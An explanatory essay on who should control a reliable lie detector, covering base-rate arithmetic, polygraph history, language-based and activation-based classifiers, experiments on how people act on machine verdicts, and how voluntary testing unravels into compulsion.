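# Who should control reliable AI lie detection

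## What a lie detector measures and what it means to control one

A lie detector is a machine that estimates whether speakers believe what they are saying. The best-known example is the polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. It makes many mistakes, and no machine yet detects lies reliably, but researchers are looking for better signals in brain activity and the wording of statements. If they succeed, someone will have to decide who may use such a machine, on whom, and under what rules.

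Suppose a parliamentary committee is investigating a contract that went to a minister's brother. The committee asks the minister in public whether she knew who owned the company, and a machine shows whether she believes her own answer. The next day, the minister borrows the machine and privately asks a clerk in her department whether he gave the contract to a newspaper. The committee's test makes it harder for a minister to hide misconduct, but an equally accurate test in the minister's hands makes it harder for anyone who works under her to report it.

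According to *Truth Be Told* in The Wilson Quarterly, police and politicians quickly rejected the polygraph when it arrived in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s because they realized that others could use it on them. Political corruption and police brutality were common at the time. Business and the federal government, which expected to be asking the questions, were more enthusiastic.

### Truth, belief and loyalty

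"Truth verification" can mean finding out whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, or whether the speaker is loyal or well-intentioned. A lie detector addresses only the speaker's belief. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone else will believe it. The statement does not have to be false. This definition is close to the most widely accepted one in philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008).

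In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, tells his Fascist guards that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta is lying, because he thinks Gris is with his cousins. By chance Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. A perfect lie detector would have flagged Ibbieta's answer as a lie, and guards who took that to mean Gris was somewhere else would have missed him.

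The opposite case, a sincere statement that is false, does more damage in practice. In 1984 Jennifer Thompson picked Ronald Cotton out of a police photographic lineup as her rapist, after hesitating between two of the pictures, according to the Innocence Project's *Ronald Cotton*. At a later trial she looked directly at Cotton and at Bobby Poole, the real attacker, and told the jury that it was Cotton, the Toronto Star reported. Cotton received a second life sentence. DNA tests eventually showed that she was wrong. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Thompson was lying. A reliable lie detector would have classified her testimony as sincere, and a jury told the result would have had one more reason to convict an innocent man.

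Such errors are common among known wrongful convictions. By May 2025, the US National Registry of Exonerations had recorded a mistaken witness identification in 995 of its 3,676 cases since 1989, according to *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a 2025 paper on how jurors judge other people's memories. The economist David Friedman points out that a buyer with a lie detector would learn whether a supplier thinks his product is good, but not whether it is. People who are good at believing what suits them, including some politicians, would also pass the test.

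A speaker can also deceive without lying. In an example from the Stanford entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him last night. A lie detector would not flag her answer, because she believes what she said. John could catch her by insisting on a yes or no, so what a lie detector finds depends a good deal on who words the questions and who can demand a direct answer.

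A questioner can also use a lie detector to test loyalty, by asking "Do you support the president?" A loyalty test tries to find out whether a person supports a ruler, party or employer, rather than whether he or she broke a rule. Keller, in *Don't Build Mindreading*, an essay against a company collecting data for "telepathy", imagines generals and company founders in 2030 putting on a headband each morning and passing a short quiz on Xi Jinping Thought. Some machines may be better at testing loyalty than at finding lies. The blogger philosophybear, in *lie detection and language models*, used the internal signals of a small language model to sort honest from dishonest descriptions of acquaintances. The method got about 75% right, compared with 52% for human observers, but philosophybear concluded that it was probably detecting concealed liking and dislike rather than dishonesty.

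A sincere answer about the future can also prove wrong because people change their minds or fail to act. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, reviewed research on the gap between intention and behaviour. In one analysis they cite, 46% of people who intended to exercise did not do it. In another study, which used daily records, 71% of the variation in intentions to exercise came from day-to-day changes within the same person. Exercise is a poor stand-in for espionage or breaking a treaty, where people may plan more carefully and have more to lose by wavering. Still, an employee who truthfully says in March that he will never sell secrets has revealed only what he intends in March, which is of little help to his employer if he is in debt by October.

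### How often a flag is right

The accuracy of a lie detector takes two numbers to describe. Sensitivity is the share of lies that the machine flags as lies. Specificity is the share of honest statements that it passes as honest. An honest statement or person that it flags anyway is a false positive. To know what a flag means, one also needs the base rate, which is the share of tested statements or people that are in fact deceptive. If *p* is the base rate, the chance that a flagged person lied is

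sens × *p* / (sens × *p* + (1 − spec) × (1 − *p*))

The share of flagged people who lied is the number of liars the machine flags divided by everyone it flags, including honest people. Suppose 100,000 employees each answer one question and one in 1,000 lies, which makes 100 liars and 99,900 honest people. A machine with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 99 of the liars and 1% of the honest people, or 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged employees lied, or about 9%. If sensitivity and specificity both rise to 99.9%, the machine flags about 100 liars and about 100 honest people, so half of the flagged employees lied.

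The same arithmetic for other base rates gives the following chances that a flagged person lied:

| Share of examinees who lie | Machine with 99% sensitivity and specificity | Machine with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

A lie detector that would be excellent for questioning a suspect against whom there is already good evidence can be nearly useless for screening a whole workforce. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, made this argument about screening staff at nuclear weapons laboratories. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph better than any real one. If the operator sets the threshold to catch most of the spies, the test flags 8 of them along with 1,598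 loyal employees. Changing the threshold to reduce false alarms can cut them to 39, but then 8 of the 10 spies pass. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold, according to the Council's figures.

The value of testing flagged people again depends on whether the machine's errors are independent of each other. If they were, a second flag from the 99% machine would raise the chance of a lie from 9% to about 91%. But errors often have a lasting cause. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups, or whom others believe to be guilty, may react to a polygraph as liars do. A retest would tend to flag the same people. Checking a flag therefore requires a different kind of evidence, such as bank records or a search. The council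 noted that no more accurate follow-up test exists for the polygraph.

From here on, a "reliable" lie detector is one with sensitivity and specificity of about 99.9%, across different groups of people and against examinees who have practised beating it. This is stricter than the statistical meaning of the word, which requires only that a test give consistent results, even if they are consistently wrong. This generous assumption lets us ask who should control the detector without returning each time to the objection that it does not work. Even a detector this accurate would make mistakes, and anyone who used it to look for a one-in-1,000 offence would accuse about as many honest people as liars.

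### The five points of control

Control of a lie detector consists of five decisions, or points of control: who may ask, what they may ask, who must answer, who runs and certifies the machine, and what may follow from a result or a refusal. Ownership settles only part of this. In the example of the minister and the clerk, parliament could own the machine on both days, but the days differed in who asked, what they asked about, and how the answer could harm the person giving it.

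The questioner is the person or body that chooses the questions and receives the answers. A law could let courts be questioners and forbid employers, or let legislators question ministers and forbid the reverse. Limits on the questions matter for accuracy as well as privacy. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not, and the National Research Council warned that examinees asked such questions may believe they are lying when their answer is factually correct. A questioner who can ask anything, for any length of time, can also get false flags on many innocent people. If errors are independent, an honest person who answers 20 questions has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag from a machine that is 99.9% accurate, and about an 18% chance from one that is 99% accurate.

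No lie detector can make anyone speak, as The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* points out. The power to compel an answer comes from something else, such as a court order, a contract or a threat. It also depends on what may follow from a refusal. American juries are not supposed to infer anything from a defendant's silence, while in England and Wales they may. Where a refusal can be treated as a sign of guilt, which is called an adverse inference, a right to refuse the test gives much less protection. Rules can also limit what follows from a failed test. The National Research Council advised that if agencies screened staff by polygraph at all, a failed test should only start an investigation and should never by itself decide anyone's job. Without a rule like that, a false positive could end an honest employee's career instead of causing some unpleasant weeks.

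The operator is whoever runs the machine and reports its result. Operators can use their judgement in setting the threshold, which determines whether there are 1,598 false alarms or 39. The council's meetings with federal agencies suggested that agencies set different thresholds, though the council called this evidence anecdotal. An operator can also misreport the result. Leonarde Keeler, who popularized the polygraph, readily told suspects that the machine showed they were lying when it did not, according to The Wilson Quarterly.

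A good arrangement at one of these points can fail because of a bad one at another. An independent laboratory might run the machine honestly for a dictator who asks every officer whether he is loyal and shoots those who fail. Even if every citizen owned a lie detector, they would learn little about a minister who never has to answer their questions.

### Where the question came from

Novelists wrote about this subject well before lawyers or philosophers of technology did. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lie Detectors* gives two examples from 1965. In John Brunner's *The Long Result*, using a lie detector openly in court is normal, but using one covertly is a gross breach of manners. In a story by Lloyd Biggle, a guilty man passes the "Truth Detector" because he wrongly believes he is innocent. The fullest treatment is *The Truth Machine* (1996) by James Halperin, a Texas coin dealer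 who had first looked into raising money to build a real one. In the novel, an infallible detector arrives in 2024. Crime falls, politicians become honest, and nations merge under a world government, partly because leaders who are tested can no longer justify separate governments.

Halperin meant this as a hopeful book, but its plot depends on the inventor having secretly programmed the machine to ignore his own lies, so he alone can still deceive everybody. The Dallas Observer's *Nothing But The Truth* reported more ordinary worries from readers who wrote to Halperin's website. One objected that the machine "would be run by someone in power", and another asked how anyone could verify the honesty of the experts who certified it. In Reason's *A Truth Machine* (2001), Halperin predicted that a society with such machines would ban them from some areas of life and repeal many laws on private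 conduct, which people put up with because they seldom get caught.

World government also appears in the remark that brought lie detection into discussions of humanity's long-term future. In *What is a Singleton?*, a note published in a journal in 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. He listed "improved surveillance (including reliable lie detection)" among the technologies that might help one to form, but did not explain how. Using lie detection, governments might test each other's promises and come to trust a common authority, or one ruler might find every rival in his own ranks and then in everyone else's. Bostrom thought a good singleton could have large benefits, such as stopping arms races, but a bad one would be a grave danger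 because no neighbouring state would be left to compete with it, invade it or take in its refugees. He thought a bad singleton might last forever if surveillance let it suppress every internal challenge.

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris made the optimistic case in a 2009 essay for the website Edge. He expected courtrooms and boardrooms to have detectors hidden behind the panelling, and people to pass in and out of "zones of obligatory candor" as calmly as they now obey smoking bans. He argued that most of the effect would come from the general belief that the machines work. He accepted that they would make errors, but replied that judges and juries do too. That is a fair reply for a criminal trial, where other evidence has already singled out the defendant, but a weaker one for a boardroom where nearly everyone is honest and the detector runs constantly. Harris also thought that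 most people would miss the freedom to lie at a press conference or in a job interview no more than they miss the freedom to undress in a restaurant. But the two cases differ, because an official at a press conference answers to the public, while a job applicant needs work from the employer who is asking the questions.

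## How well machines detect lies now and how people use their verdicts

Nobody has yet demonstrated a lie detector that is close to 99.9% accurate. The best estimate of accuracy for machines that judge the wording of a statement is 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) calculated this in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* by combining results from 3,653 models built over 25 years. If 100 people in a workforce of 100,000 lie, a machine that is right 74.4% of the time about both liars and honest people would flag 74 of the liars and more than 25,000 honest employees.

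### Body, face, brain and language

The polygraph relies on bodily signs of the fear of being caught, but fear of the test itself can produce the same signs. In 2003 the National Research Council concluded that this ambiguity is inherent in the signals, so further work on the polygraph would improve its accuracy only modestly. Since then, engineers have made body signals easier to collect. *The emergence of “truth machines”?* (Oravec, 2022) describes contactless breathing sensors and EyeDetect, a commercial test that judges truthfulness from eye movements over 30 minutes. Unlike a polygraph, a webcam could be used to test people without their knowledge.

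Other methods look for signs of lying in the face or voice. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that "microexpressions", which last a fraction of a second, reveal emotions that people are trying to hide. In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration began training airport staff to look for them and other signs on a list of 94 criteria. The programme had cost US$900 million by 2013. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, it led to racial profiling, and the agency never showed scientifically that it could work. There is no good evidence that microexpressions distinguish liars from honest people, so a camera that detected them better than airport staff do would not solve the problem.

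Functional MRI is used to look for signs of deception in the brain itself by tracking changes in blood oxygen. Companies have sold it as a lie detection service for more than a decade, although Oravec describes the scientific support as still emerging. The examinee has to keep still inside a large scanner, so secret use is almost impossible, and an unwilling examinee can spoil the scan by moving.

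Analyzing language requires the least cooperation from the speaker. A questioner can run a program on a recorded speech or years-old emails without the speaker's knowledge. Much of the recent research uses language, and one blogger can do this kind of research in an afternoon.

### Training on known lies

A language-based lie detector is usually a classifier, which is a program that sorts items into categories. To build one, researchers collect statements that they have labelled as lies or as honest, and turn each statement into a list of numbers. These can be simple counts of words, or the "activations" that a language model computes as it processes the text. The program then finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum separates the lies from the honest statements as well as possible. In logistic regression, a common method, the estimated chance that a statement is a lie is

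1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here the *x*s are the numbers that describe the statement, and the program chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* during training. An operator who wants fewer false positives can flag only statements with an estimated chance above, say, 80% instead of 50%. Finally, the researchers test the classifier on statements they held back from training.

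A classifier trained on wrong labels will tend to repeat those errors, and the labels are often doubtful. Only 12% of the 289 research reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements that the researchers could check, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or to be honest but could not verify what they wrote. In 26%, researchers inferred the labels, for instance from court decisions or readers' impressions. If researchers labelled testimony from Ronald Cotton's trials according to the verdicts, they would train a classifier to treat an innocent man's denials as lies.

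Even when the labels are correct, a high score may not show that a classifier can detect lies. About a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid workers on another website wrote the fake ones. A classifier can score well on these by learning how the two groups of writers differ, which would not help it tell whether a minister is lying.

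Laboratory lies also differ from real ones. Nearly two thirds of the reports studied completely invented stories, while real liars often put one false detail into a true story. Participants usually lie because a researcher told them to, and they lose little if the lie fails. Classifiers trained on such lies lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy, on average, when researchers tested them on a different dataset. Some that could recognize lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions. Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on a different dataset.

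The models did especially badly when one kind of statement was rare. In collections where 90% of the statements belonged to one category, their average accuracy was about 84%, while a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 90%. Screening a workforce would be much harder, because far more than 90% of the answers are likely to be honest.

Loconte and colleagues think that accuracy has hit a ceiling of 70–75%, since people who score statements by hand with a checklist also reach about 70%. Newer technology has helped little so far: language models retrained for the task beat simple statistical models by 3.5 points, while large language models, mostly just prompted, did 1.2 points worse than the simple models. But the review covers only methods tried up to March 2025, mostly on poor data, so the words people choose may still contain a better signal.

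### A machine that reads feelings

In August 2026, the blogger philosophybear published the analysis of descriptions of acquaintances mentioned earlier, which offers some evidence of a more reliable signal of lying. It used statements from the Miami University Deception Detection Database, for which 80 people each chose someone they liked and someone they disliked, then described each one twice, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. Classifiers using the activations of the small language model Ministral-3-8B were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for people who watched videos of the statements. The classifiers also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the honest statements as lies.

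Part of this success came from the material. Simply counting words gave 67% accuracy on the Miami statements but only 55% on another collection the blogger tried. When everyone talks about the same thing, there is less irrelevant variation to hide the signs of a lie.

In a second version, the method received two descriptions by the same speaker, both positive or both negative, and had to pick the false one. It was right for 87.4% of the pairs. In a third version, it also received the speaker's other two descriptions, with labels showing which was false, and was right for 94.3% of the pairs.

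These last two figures are easy to overrate, because the method relied on exactly one statement in each pair being false. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a classifier that judges 74.8% of single statements correctly would pick the lie from about 83% of unrelated pairs without any extra information about the speaker. The blogger argues that investigators often have earlier statements by a suspect that they know to be true or false, and could get the suspect to produce more. That is a good reason to take the comparison with past statements seriously, but an investigator with two new statements rarely knows that exactly one is a lie.

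The 94.3% result has another weakness. If the method already has the information that Ann's criticism of Bob is false, and it can identify a piece of her praise as also being about Bob, it can classify the praise as honest without detecting any sign of honesty in her language. The blogger checked for this and found that the method matched descriptions of the same acquaintance no better than chance, but still called the result provisional.

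The suspicion that the method detects feelings rather than lies came from comparing praise with criticism. If lying itself changed people's language, the same pattern should separate honest from false statements in both. The blogger found that the patterns for praise and criticism were unrelated, or even slightly opposite, which would make sense if the method is detecting feelings. People who give false praise are hiding dislike, while people who give false criticism are hiding liking, so a trace of dislike is evidence that praise is false but that criticism is honest.

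There is therefore no reason to expect this method to show whether a clerk gave a contract to a newspaper. But it does seem to detect whether people mean what they write about someone, which is what a loyalty test needs. A president could look for officials who secretly despised him by ordering them to write some honest and some false descriptions of other people, then comparing these with their speeches in his honour. The test would put law-abiding officials who disliked him at risk and clear corrupt ones who admired him.

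Nobody has tested the method on political loyalty, and official praise of a leader may be too formulaic to reveal much. Even so, machines may become good at detecting disloyalty before they become good at detecting wrongdoing. That would help rulers and employers much more than the people who want to hold them to account. The blogger published the work as a warning, and expected lie detection to give more power to people who already have it.

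### Asking a chatbot

Asking a language model whether someone is lying works less well than training a classifier on a model's activations. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol picked the false statement in 69.2% of the Miami pairs, while the classifier trained on activations from Ministral, a far smaller model, picked it in 87.4%.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tried to improve such judgements with expert knowledge. They gave four language models 700 statements from five collections, including the Miami one. In half the runs, the models could consult the main writings on one of seven theories of deception before answering. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without them, about the same as people.

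The theories greatly affected how many people the models accused but hardly changed their accuracy. The "verifiability approach" holds that honest people offer details that someone could check, and models with access to its literature judged only 32% of statements honest. "Truth-default theory" holds that most people are honest and assume that others are too, and models with access to its literature judged 88% of statements honest. An operator could therefore make most examinees pass or most fail by choosing a different respectable theory, without making the machine any better at finding liars.

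According to a December 2026 headline in The Skeptic, AI is no better than people at spotting a liar. This fairly describes the four models in Markowitz and Levine's study, although two of them, GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024. But it understates the accuracy of trained classifiers, which clearly beat people on the kinds of statements they were trained on. Neither kind of program is accurate enough to justify punishing someone.

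### What the polygraph's history adds

The National Research Council's review shows how a fairly good laboratory result can mislead a government. The council found 57 usable studies of polygraph accuracy, all concerning specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Together they showed that the polygraph did much better than chance, but the council thought they almost certainly overstated its accuracy in real investigations. Participants in a mock crime had little to fear. In studies of real cases, some examiners already knew the evidence, and the test could affect the outcome that researchers later used to judge it. For instance, if a suspect gives up and confesses after failing the test, even a false confession makes the test seem right.

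The imaginary polygraph in the council's spy-screening example had an "accuracy index" of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance that a randomly chosen liar would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest person. That is higher than the council expected in practice, yet at its more sensitive setting the polygraph flagged about 200 loyal employees for every spy it caught. The 87.4% result for the Miami pairs similarly measures how often a lie looked more suspicious than an honest statement by the same speaker. A machine can therefore pick the lie out of a pair nine times in ten and still be useless for screening a workforce for ten spies. In the National Research Council's calculations, the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty one depends far more on the base rate than on the machine's accuracy or threshold.

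The council did think that inaccurate tests could be useful. They might deter spying or prompt admissions if people believe the machine works. But an agency that also believes this may relax its other precautions, and a spy who has passed the test could then do more harm.

### How people act on a verdict

Most people hesitate to call someone a liar, partly because a false accusation can hurt both the accuser and the accused. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues tested whether a machine would change this. They asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. They trained a classifier on 1,536 of these statements. It was right 67% of the time, flagging 81% of the lies but also 47% of the honest statements.

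Then 2,040 Americans each judged one statement and earned 50p if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four groups. The first group had no machine, and everyone in the second saw its verdict. In the third and fourth, judges could ask to buy the verdict for 5p, but those in the fourth who asked learned it was unavailable and got their money back. Judges who saw or could request the verdict knew the machine did better than people on average, but not how accurate it was.

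The researchers reported how often each group made accusations and what share of those accusations were right. Multiplying the two gives the number of lying and honest writers accused:

| Group | Judges who made an accusation | Lying writers accused per 100 statements | Honest writers accused per 100 statements | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 19% | 8 | 11 | 46% |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 30% | 18 | 12 | 56% |
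| Verdict for sale | 32% | 16 | 15 | 51% |
| Verdict offered but withheld | 23% | 11 | 12 | 48% |

Showing everyone the verdict led to many more accusations of liars and hardly any more of honest writers. Offering it for sale increased accusations against both. Only 31% of the judges who were offered the verdict bought it, but those who did usually followed it. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of buyers accused the writer, compared with 40% of the judges who were shown the same verdict without asking for it. When it was "true", only 6% of buyers made an accusation.

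Buyers may have been more suspicious to begin with, but the fourth group suggests that this was not the main reason. In that group, 28% of the judges who asked for the verdict but did not get it made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who never asked, a difference that could be due to chance. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a machine lets people shift responsibility for an accusation. But many judges may simply have wanted to be right, since the researchers also found that judges were more likely to request the verdict if they thought the machine was better than people. Nils Köbis, one of the researchers, expected wide use of such machines to increase mistrust but thought it might also make negotiations more honest, according to UA Ruhr's *Prof. Nils Köbis researches lying algorithm* (2024).

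If every judge had followed the machine's verdict, 67% of the judgements would have been correct, but the judges would have accused nearly half of the honest writers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a successful lie. Accused writers in this experiment lost a small bonus, which is much less serious than the loss of freedom a suspect in a police station might face.

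People resist accusations even from a machine that detects lies much better than they do. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people ten statements each about matters such as car accidents and missed deadlines. Half of the statements were lies. Each statement came with a verdict from an invented AI system, which was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others, and participants knew which accuracy applied to them. The AI's verdicts and the participants' own judgements used the same 100-point scale, from certain lie to certain truth.

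Participants moved an average of 19 points towards "truth" when the verdict was "lie", but only 5 points towards "lie" when it was "truth". They also moved further from confident verdicts, especially confident "lie" verdicts. Part of this is built into the scale, since anyone who ignored the AI and stayed near the middle would end up further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one. But the scale cannot explain why participants resisted "lie" verdicts more than "truth" verdicts.

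Resistance to the better AI's verdicts lowered accuracy. On the same kind of index that the National Research Council used, that AI scored 0.90 alone, but its users scored only 0.76. Users of the worse AI scored 0.57, which was not clearly different from its own 0.54. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues describe, a classifier was right 69% of the time alone, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it.

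These results are compatible with von Schenk's. In both experiments, people who received an accusation without asking for it often rejected it, but von Schenk's buyers usually accepted the accusations they received. Many proposals for using AI in court or in policing require a human to make the final decision. That requirement may protect examinees when the human is a reluctant outsider, such as a juror. It would probably protect them less when the human is a security officer who asked for the machine. No experiment has tested such officers, though, and the people in these studies were strangers playing for small sums.

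Telling people how accurate a machine is can help when the machine is inaccurate. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was honest, then could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. The researchers set up three AI advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some participants knew their adviser's accuracy.

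The most accurate adviser improved people's results whether or not they knew its accuracy. The least accurate one made them do worse than they had alone, but only when they didn't know how inaccurate it was. Bhattacharya and colleagues attributed this harm to exaggerated expectations of AI. Inaccurate machines may therefore do the most damage where their owners can keep the error rate secret. Disclosure does less to make people use an accurate machine well, since participants in the 2025 experiment knew that their AI was right 89% of the time and still overruled it.

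### Proving that a machine works in the field

A trial would have to be much larger than most existing studies to show that a lie detector is reliable. If a machine produces no false positives in 3,000 independent honest answers, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it produces one, the same confidence requires about 4,700 answers. Testing sensitivity to the same standard requires just as many lies. Each group of people for whom the machine is claimed to be reliable needs its own test of this size. In the Miami data, philosophybear's method picked the lie from 93% of the women's pairs and 82% of the men's, but 80 speakers are too few to tell whether that gap is real.

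The trial would also need people who chose to lie and had something to lose if caught, and an independent way to identify them. A tax office, for example, could ask people selected for random audits whether they own property abroad. Few people forget that they own a house, so a false answer would almost always be a lie. The office would seal the machine's verdicts until the auditors had finished, because otherwise a flag could lead them to search harder and find more. Tax evaders may be rare, so the office might have to question hundreds of thousands of people to collect 3,000 lies. Success would show only that the machine works for questions like this one, so it would need another trial before anyone used it for questions about espionage or loyalty.

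The developers should not be able to adjust the machine after seeing the results. Loconte and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their analysis plan in advance, "freeze" the trained model, and then test it on newly collected data. The National Research Council wanted much of the research on lie detection to come under an organization that neither uses lie detectors nor is committed to any particular technique. Otherwise, a police force might be evaluating a machine it had already bought.

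Finally, some of the examinees should be trying to beat the machine. The council warned that people can deliberately alter every signal the polygraph records, and that the spies governments most want to catch have the strongest reasons to learn how. A convincing trial would give some participants a copy of the machine, months to practise on it and a large reward for every lie it missed.

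## How voluntary testing can become compulsory

Suppose a lie detector passes such a trial, and parliament lets anyone use it on people who agree to a test. A job applicant who turns down a free, accurate test of her honesty gives the employer a reason to wonder why, and the more applicants take the test, the worse her refusal looks. Optional disclosure becomes universal because people assume that anyone who stays silent has something to hide, a process economists call unraveling.

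### Five applicants and a free test

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number and is not allowed to lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. A ban on lying is therefore enough to make stating the exact number the seller's best choice, even when the number is low or he has no competitors.

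A reliable lie detector would work like that ban on lying, and would cover almost anything people know about themselves. Suppose five people apply for jobs at a chain of shops that would pay £30,000 a year to someone who never steals. The chain expects each applicant to steal as much as they did in their last job, and lowers their pay by that amount. Without a test, it knows only that the applicants stole an average of £2,000 a year, so it offers everyone £28,000. Then it offers them a free lie detector test on the question "How much did you steal each year in your last job?"

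| Applicant | Stole per year | Pay after taking the test | Pay after refusing, if everyone more honest has taken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £0 | £30,000 | £28,000 |
| Ben | £1,000 | £29,000 | £27,500 |
| Cara | £2,000 | £28,000 | £27,000 |
| Dev | £3,000 | £27,000 | £26,500 |
| Ed | £4,000 | £26,000 | £26,000 |

Ana takes the test and gets £30,000. The other four stole £2,500 on average, so the offer to untested applicants falls to £27,500. Ben can now gain £1,500 by taking the test, and when he does, the offer falls again. Cara and Dev then take the test for the same reason. Only Ed has nothing to gain from it, so the chain can infer from his refusal that he stole the most.

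Nobody forced Dev to take the test, but he agreed to a pay cut from £28,000 to £27,000 because refusing would have cut his pay to £26,500. Cara earns what she would have earned if the test had never existed, but she had to admit her thefts to keep that pay. Many people would still call the result fair, since Ana had in effect been paying for Ed's thefts. The process would work the same way if employers asked applicants whether they planned to have a baby, but the result would be harder to call fair.

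Unraveling requires a test that places little burden on examinees, results that they can show to others, and observers who treat a refusal as evidence against the person refusing. Dev gains only £500 by taking the test, so he would refuse if the fees, time or embarrassment amounted to a £600 loss for each applicant. He and Ed would then keep their secrets and earn £26,500 each. If the loss were above £2,000, even Ana would refuse, and unraveling would never start.

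In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a salesman who can hide facts but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman holds back is very unfavourable. This result depends on the buyer knowing when the salesman is holding something back, which in effect means being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom recognized this as an extreme assumption, but a reliable lie detector would make it realistic.

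Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A law that let applicants choose three questions for their own test might therefore protect them less than it seems to, because employers would draw conclusions from the questions applicants avoided.

### Why consent may protect little

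In *Unraveling Privacy*, the law professor Scott Peppet (2011) applied this reasoning to personal data. He described drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a discount, and job applicants who added verified drug tests to their résumés. Privacy scholars had mostly proposed giving people more control over their data, but Peppet argued that control offers little protection from unraveling, because anyone who can release their data can be pressured to do so. A company was installing iris scanners across León, Mexico. Convicted criminals had to enrol, and the company expected everyone else to join voluntarily. An executive explained that opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

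Lie detectors would remove some of the obstacles to unraveling that Peppet described, though he was not writing about them. One obstacle is that claims can be hard to verify. To prove her work history, an applicant needs a former employer who keeps records and answers queries, but with a lie detector she would need only her memory. Another is that a person may stay silent because she doesn't know the answer, and she cannot prove that she doesn't know. A lie detector would let her prove it, so silence would have one fewer innocent explanation.

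A third obstacle is that observers may not know how bad the hidden facts are. Before US law required nutrition labels, Peppet reports, low-fat salad dressings carried them and fattier ones did not. An unlabeled dressing could contain any amount of fat, so shoppers could not tell the fattiest from the moderately fatty. An employer has the same problem when applicants refuse to answer "How much did you steal?" But "Did you steal?" has only two possible answers. Every honest applicant gains by answering it, and once they have, the employer can presume that anyone who refuses is a thief.

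A law requiring consent would still be worth having, because it would forbid secret tests through a webcam and stop the police from testing a suspect by force. But it would cover only one point of control, who must answer, and would not settle what may happen to someone who refuses. An inspector who interviewed Dev would find that he understood the test, faced no threat and was better off than if he had refused. He was hurt because Ana, Ben and Cara had consented before him, and he had no say in their decisions.

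### How far unraveling goes in practice

People do not treat silence as harshly as the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes an experiment in which 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played a game in pairs for 45 rounds. In each round, the "sender" saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the "receiver" or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should show it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

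About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed their number, compared with 44.5% of those with a 2. Receivers who never learned the hidden numbers guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when the sender was silent, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by hiding it. Receivers did not become more suspicious when the stakes were raised tenfold or when they were shown how often senders had revealed each number. But when players learned the true number after every round, their behaviour eventually matched the theory.

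This suggests that unraveling depends on who observes the refusals. An insurer or a large employer can track how thousands of people who refused a test turned out, while a voter seldom learns what a minister who refused was hiding. Peppet expected a similar imbalance, with firms able to force disclosure from consumers but not the other way around. If he is right, voluntary lie detection would put more pressure on clerks than on ministers.

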